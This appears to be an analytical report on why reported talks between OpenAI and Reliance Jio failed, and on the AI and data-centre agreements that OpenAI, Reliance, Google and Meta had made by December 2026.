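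The order of events is unclear too. Storyboard18 reported that Reliance deepened its partnerships with Google and Meta when the OpenAI talks stalled. But Reliance announced its agreements with both companies in August, before The Economic Times reported on the OpenAI talks on 9 September. Either the talks had stalled by August and the newspaper's sources were out of date, or Reliance signed with Google and Meta while still talking to OpenAI. The second seems more likely, because companies often negotiate with several partners at once and neither agreement was announced as exclusive.

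### Why the talks may have failed

Commercial terms are the only reported explanation for the failure of the talks, but that could cover many things, including the rent in Jamnagar, Jio's share of each subscription, or the price of API access. It seems unlikely that OpenAI simply refused to lower its prices for Indian consumers, since it launched ChatGPT Go in August and was giving it away by November.

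The companies may have disagreed about who would pay for a bundle. Every free user takes up computing power, which Google could provide with its own chips and fund from advertising profits, while OpenAI was still raising billions of dollars from investors. If Jio wanted a full-strength product free for 18 months, Google was better placed to supply it. This is an inference from what Google later offered, and nobody has reported what Jio asked of OpenAI.

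Google and Meta also had shares in Jio Platforms. In August 2025 Ambani announced that Jio would list on the stock market by the first half of 2026, so both had a reason to want Jio to do well, preferably with their own AI. Reliance had also worked with them for years. But they were minority shareholders, and no report describes either of them objecting to OpenAI. Reliance also reportedly talked to OpenAI for months despite their stakes. The shareholdings make Reliance's choice of Google and Meta easier to understand, but they are weak evidence about why the OpenAI talks ended.

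Disagreement over who would control hosting may also have contributed to the failure. Reliance had reportedly considered running OpenAI's models itself. With Tata, OpenAI negotiated to rent data-centre capacity, which would let OpenAI run the models and keep control of the weights. TCS was also offering to be a fairly neutral host, since it wanted to keep its data centres open to OpenAI's competitors, such as Anthropic, according to Storyboard18. Reliance was by then helping to sell both Llama and Gemini to the businesses that OpenAI wanted as customers.

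Microsoft's rights over OpenAI's API could also have caused trouble, whereas Google could let Reliance promote Gemini Enterprise without another company's permission. All of this is consistent with a disagreement about control, but it doesn't establish that there was one. Reliance later signed a lease with Meta, so it was not opposed to being a landlord.

Reliance's schedule in Jamnagar would explain OpenAI's choice only if Tata had promised to deliver sooner, and none of the December accounts mentions such a promise. Reliance had little finished capacity to offer in 2025. Business Today's *Reliance Intelligence is building a sovereign AI backbone in Jamnagar* (2026) reports that as late as June 2026, Akash Ambani told shareholders the first 120 megawatts there would be ready by the end of that year. That is less than a quarter of what OpenAI was reportedly seeking from TCS. But HyperVault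 was no further ahead. TCS and the investment firm TPG had announced their funding for it only in November 2025, and its large data centres were still plans.

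## What each company had signed by December 2026

In February 2026, the month of the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi, OpenAI announced agreements with Tata and Reliance. It will rent data-centre capacity from Tata. Its agreement with Reliance is much smaller and covers the search function of a streaming app.

### OpenAI's agreement with Tata

OpenAI became the first customer of HyperVault, TCS's data-centre business. It will start with 100 megawatts and plans to expand to one gigawatt. Press reports in December 2025 had described talks about at least 500 megawatts. Those reports may have been describing a later stage, or the companies may have settled on a smaller start. One gigawatt is also the minimum that Bloomberg's sources gave in September 2025, when OpenAI was still looking for local partners.

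The 100 megawatts is a better measure of the deal than the gigawatt, because OpenAI can limit its risk by starting small and seeing how many Indians pay for its products before it takes much more space.

The agreement gives OpenAI a place in India to run its own models, which it lacked in early 2025. It doesn't help OpenAI sell ChatGPT to consumers, which was the point of the reported talks about Jio, and OpenAI has kept doing that itself. In October 2026, OpenAI executive Vijaye Raji said the company was developing Hindi voices and trying to win over Indian developers and businesses, according to Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026).

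### ChatGPT in JioHotstar

On 19 February OpenAI announced a partnership with JioHotstar, the streaming service of Reliance's media company JioStar. JioStar's *JioHotstar Launches ChatGPT-Branded Conversational Streaming in India* (2026) describes two products, one in each company's app.

JioHotstar viewers can say or type what they feel like watching, such as a film to watch with visiting parents, instead of searching for a title. The app sends the request through OpenAI's API to a model that interprets it, then suggests programmes from its catalogue. The search works in several languages and carries the ChatGPT brand. The companies also promised answers about scores and key moments in live sport.

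The other product runs the opposite way. People who ask ChatGPT what to watch would get recommendations with links to JioHotstar.

The search has launched. In June 2026 Ambani listed it among the features JioHotstar had introduced in the year to March, according to Reliance Industries' *Webcast & Transcript* (2026). On 30 October JioStar's Ishan Chatterjee told investors that it was available in the app and that engagement with it had grown by 75% in a quarter. He didn't say how many people used it, so its users could still be a small share of JioHotstar's 440 million monthly users. He also didn't mention the links inside ChatGPT, and there is no known report of their launch.

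JioHotstar's viewers get a search tool that works only inside the streaming app, and the announcement included no ChatGPT subscription. This arrangement differs from both deals reported in 2025. Under the distribution proposal, Jio's customers would have bought or received ChatGPT itself. The JioHotstar arrangement does show OpenAI's brand to a very large audience, which may lead some viewers to ChatGPT later.

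The partnership also differs from the reported plan for Reliance to resell OpenAI's API. JioStar uses the API in its own product, as any business customer could, and does not sell access to other companies. The agreement does not involve hosting either, since OpenAI's API still ran only on Microsoft's cloud when the companies announced the partnership.

No wider agreement between OpenAI and Reliance or Jio was publicly known by early December 2026. Ambani's June speech also gave no sign of one. He named Google, Meta and Nvidia as the partners of Reliance Intelligence, and mentioned ChatGPT only when discussing the media business.

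### What Reliance is building in Jamnagar

In June 2026, Reliance agreed to build a 168-megawatt data centre in Jamnagar for Meta to lease, with an option to expand. The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026) reports that Reliance is to deliver it within two years, which would be by June 2028.

Reliance will design, build and operate the site, and supply its renewable power and network connections. Desalinated seawater will cool the machines. *Meta strikes its first India data-centre deal with Reliance* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta will pay the full cost of the power and water on top of its lease. Meta will therefore bear any increase in electricity prices.

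In October Reliance's chief financial officer, V. Srikanth, told investors that Reliance was building a site for a "hyperscaler", a company that runs computing on a very large scale, and that the customer would pay for the AI chips. He didn't name Meta, but this seems to be the same project, since no other such tenant in Jamnagar is publicly known. Under this arrangement, Reliance avoids buying the most expensive equipment and Meta keeps control of its own models. According to the companies' joint statement, the site will serve Meta's global infrastructure, so it won't necessarily process Indian users' questions.

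Reliance is building separate capacity for its own AI business. Ambani told shareholders in June that the first 120 megawatts in Jamnagar would start operating by the end of 2026. Reliance was also preparing an initial set of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which he said would match more than 75,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips at running models. The full 120 megawatts could match more than 200,000 H100s. Both figures count H100s, and Reliance would need far fewer GB300s.

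By October the schedule seemed to have slipped. Asked about spending on data centres, Srikanth said Reliance would finish 44 megawatts in the next four to six months, that is, between the end of February and the end of April 2027. He said "another 120-megawatt" was planned but would take some time.

Srikanth didn't say where either project was, so the delay is an inference, but Ambani's numbers support it. If the initial chips provide 75,000 of the 200,000 H100 equivalents, they should need about three-eighths of the 120 megawatts, or 45 megawatts. That is almost exactly the 44 megawatts Srikanth was still waiting for, so the 44 megawatts is probably the beginning of the Jamnagar project. Reliance is very unlikely to have had the full 120 megawatts running in early December.

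All of these projects are small next to the three gigawatts that Bloomberg's sources described in January 2025. OpenAI's first stage with Tata is about 3% of that figure, Reliance's first phase is 4%, and Meta's site is just under 6%. The two Jamnagar projects total 288 megawatts, which is less than a tenth of the three gigawatts and less than a third of the one gigawatt in the January 2025 statement that Entrepreneur India quoted.

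Reliance still plans to build far more. In February 2026 it announced plans to spend $110 billion on data centres over seven years, according to The Economist's *Can Mukesh Ambani pull off his biggest gamble yet?* (2026). That is nearly $16 billion a year, slightly more than the $15.2 billion of capital spending by the whole conglomerate in the year to March 2026. Reliance would have to roughly double its capital spending or cut back elsewhere. In October Srikanth described capital spending as almost flat, so the increase had not yet begun.

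### Who supplies what

Since 2023 Reliance has divided its AI business among several American companies. The table combines the earlier agreements with those of 2026.

| Partner | What it brings | What Reliance contributes or keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips for Reliance's own capacity | The site and its solar power |
| Google | A cloud region in Jamnagar, access to its TPU chips, and Gemini for consumers and businesses | Clean power, the network and access to Jio's customers |
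| Meta, as a supplier | Llama models and 30% of the funding for a joint venture | 70% of the funding, and hosting in India |
| Meta, as a tenant | Rent, plus the cost of power and water | Ownership and operation of the data centre |
| OpenAI | The model behind JioHotstar's search | The app, its viewers and its programmes |

In December 2026 Reliance added a joint venture with Accenture, a consulting and IT services company that competes with TCS.

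Google and Meta also invested in Jio Platforms in 2020. Outlook Business reported that Reliance held 66.43% of the company, Meta 9.98% and Google 7.73% when it filed its draft prospectus in June 2026. Jio listed on the stock market in the last week of October, which was due to reduce Reliance's stake by less than two percentage points.

The two American shareholders had less formal influence than their stakes suggest. According to Asia Tech Review's *Reliance Jio heads for record India IPO*, neither had a nominee on Jio's board when it filed, and both would lose the right to nominate one after the listing. They were not selling their shares, so they still had a financial interest in Jio's success.

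Some later accounts overstate Meta's position in Reliance's AI business. The Economist wrote that Meta had taken roughly a third of Reliance Intelligence in December 2025. It was probably referring to Meta's 30% stake in the joint venture for Llama services, which would leave Reliance owning Reliance Intelligence's other businesses, including its computing capacity.

No exclusive arrangement is publicly known. Google's cloud region is dedicated to Reliance, and Reliance is building Meta's site to Meta's requirements, but neither is known to stop Reliance from working with a competitor. Reliance already offers Indian businesses both Llama and Gemini, and a Jio customer can use Gemini through one Reliance app and ChatGPT's search through another. Business Standard's *Jio IPO* reports that Jio told potential investors its reach allowed it to distribute both its own and other companies' digital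 services.

Reliance has kept control of Jio's customers. It is the only distributor of Jio's prepaid services, and its advance payments to Jio for recharge vouchers equalled 77% of Jio's operating revenue in the year to March 2026, according to Asia Tech Review. An AI company that wants to reach those customers through their phone plans has to deal with Reliance.

### Bargaining power or dependence

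In his June speech, Ambani told shareholders that no company could build the future alone, and that Reliance would therefore combine the best foreign technology with Indian infrastructure and expertise. Jio filed its draft prospectus the same day, which gave him a reason to present the partnerships as a strength.

Still, having several suppliers gives Reliance bargaining power, because it can turn to another if one asks too much. Bordoloi (2025), in *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft*, described India as a key market in a "gold rush for the next billion AI users". Jio had 542 million customers by the end of September 2026, and several AI companies wanted to reach them.

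Having several partners also protects Reliance against losing one of them. If Meta lost interest in the venture, Reliance could technically keep running its copies of Llama. Those copies would gradually fall behind newer models, but Reliance's business customers would not lose their service immediately. Reliance could not do the same with Gemini or ChatGPT, because Google and OpenAI keep the weights.

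The end of Google's free offer will show how much bargaining power Reliance has. The first Jio customers to claim the offer will finish their 18 months around the end of April 2027. Few are likely to pay the normal price, which is about nine times the 218.8 rupees a month that Jio earned from an average customer in the September 2026 quarter. Google and Jio could extend the offer, agree on a much cheaper plan or let the customers go back to the free version of Gemini. Having many partners will have benefited Reliance if it can get a good price from Google or credibly threaten to promote a competitor.

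The less flattering reading is that Reliance is selling foreign AI under an Indian name. In the same speech, Ambani said India should not be "a mere consumer of AI created elsewhere" and called the Jamnagar project a "sovereign AI backbone". Reliance will own the Jamnagar buildings and power them with its own solar energy, but the chips come from Nvidia. Its best-known consumer and business AI services also depend on models that Google, Meta and OpenAI trained.

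If the joint venture runs Llama in India, as Ambani promised, its service can usefully be called "sovereign" in the sense that customers will get local inference. But local hosting doesn't make Llama an Indian model or enable Reliance to train the next one.

Reliance wants to offer more than other companies' models. Ambani announced services for small shops, healthcare, education and farming, as well as a general assistant called JioBharatIQ, all designed to work in 22 Indian languages. He didn't say whose models would power them, and in the part of his speech about Reliance Intelligence, he didn't name any finished model from the 2023 project with Nvidia.

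The Economist doubts that Reliance can become more than an infrastructure provider in AI. It notes that the group was much better at opening shops than at making shopping apps, and that its streaming service owes its size to a merger with Disney's Hotstar. An unnamed venture capitalist in Bangalore told the magazine that Reliance would struggle to attract top developers. These arguments rest on Reliance's record in other industries, so they are suggestive but not decisive. Under the Meta lease, Reliance is to provide a building, power and a network, which fits the magazine's view well.

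Reliance has protected itself fairly well against a dispute with any one supplier. It is much more exposed to US restrictions on exporting advanced chips or models to India, because Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all American. Training its own language model would reduce that exposure, but Reliance would still need chips to run the model.

### What came of the 2025 proposals

The table covers the proposals that directly involved both OpenAI and Reliance. "None found" means no agreement was publicly known by early December 2026.

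| Proposal | What the press reported in 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Jio sells or distributes ChatGPT | The Information reported talks in March, citing two people | None found. Jio offers Google AI Pro, and OpenAI sells ChatGPT directly |
| Reliance resells OpenAI's API to businesses | The Information reported in March that Reliance had discussed it | None found. JioStar uses the API for JioHotstar's search |
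| Reliance runs OpenAI's models in Jamnagar | The Information reported the idea in March, apparently from one source | None found. Reliance plans to host Llama in India through its venture with Meta |
| Reliance sells data-centre capacity to OpenAI | The Information reported the idea in March, and The Economic Times reported in December that talks with Reliance had ended without a deal | None found. OpenAI signed with HyperVault, and Meta agreed to lease a site in Jamnagar |
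| Reliance invests in OpenAI | The Information reported talks in June, citing two people | None found |
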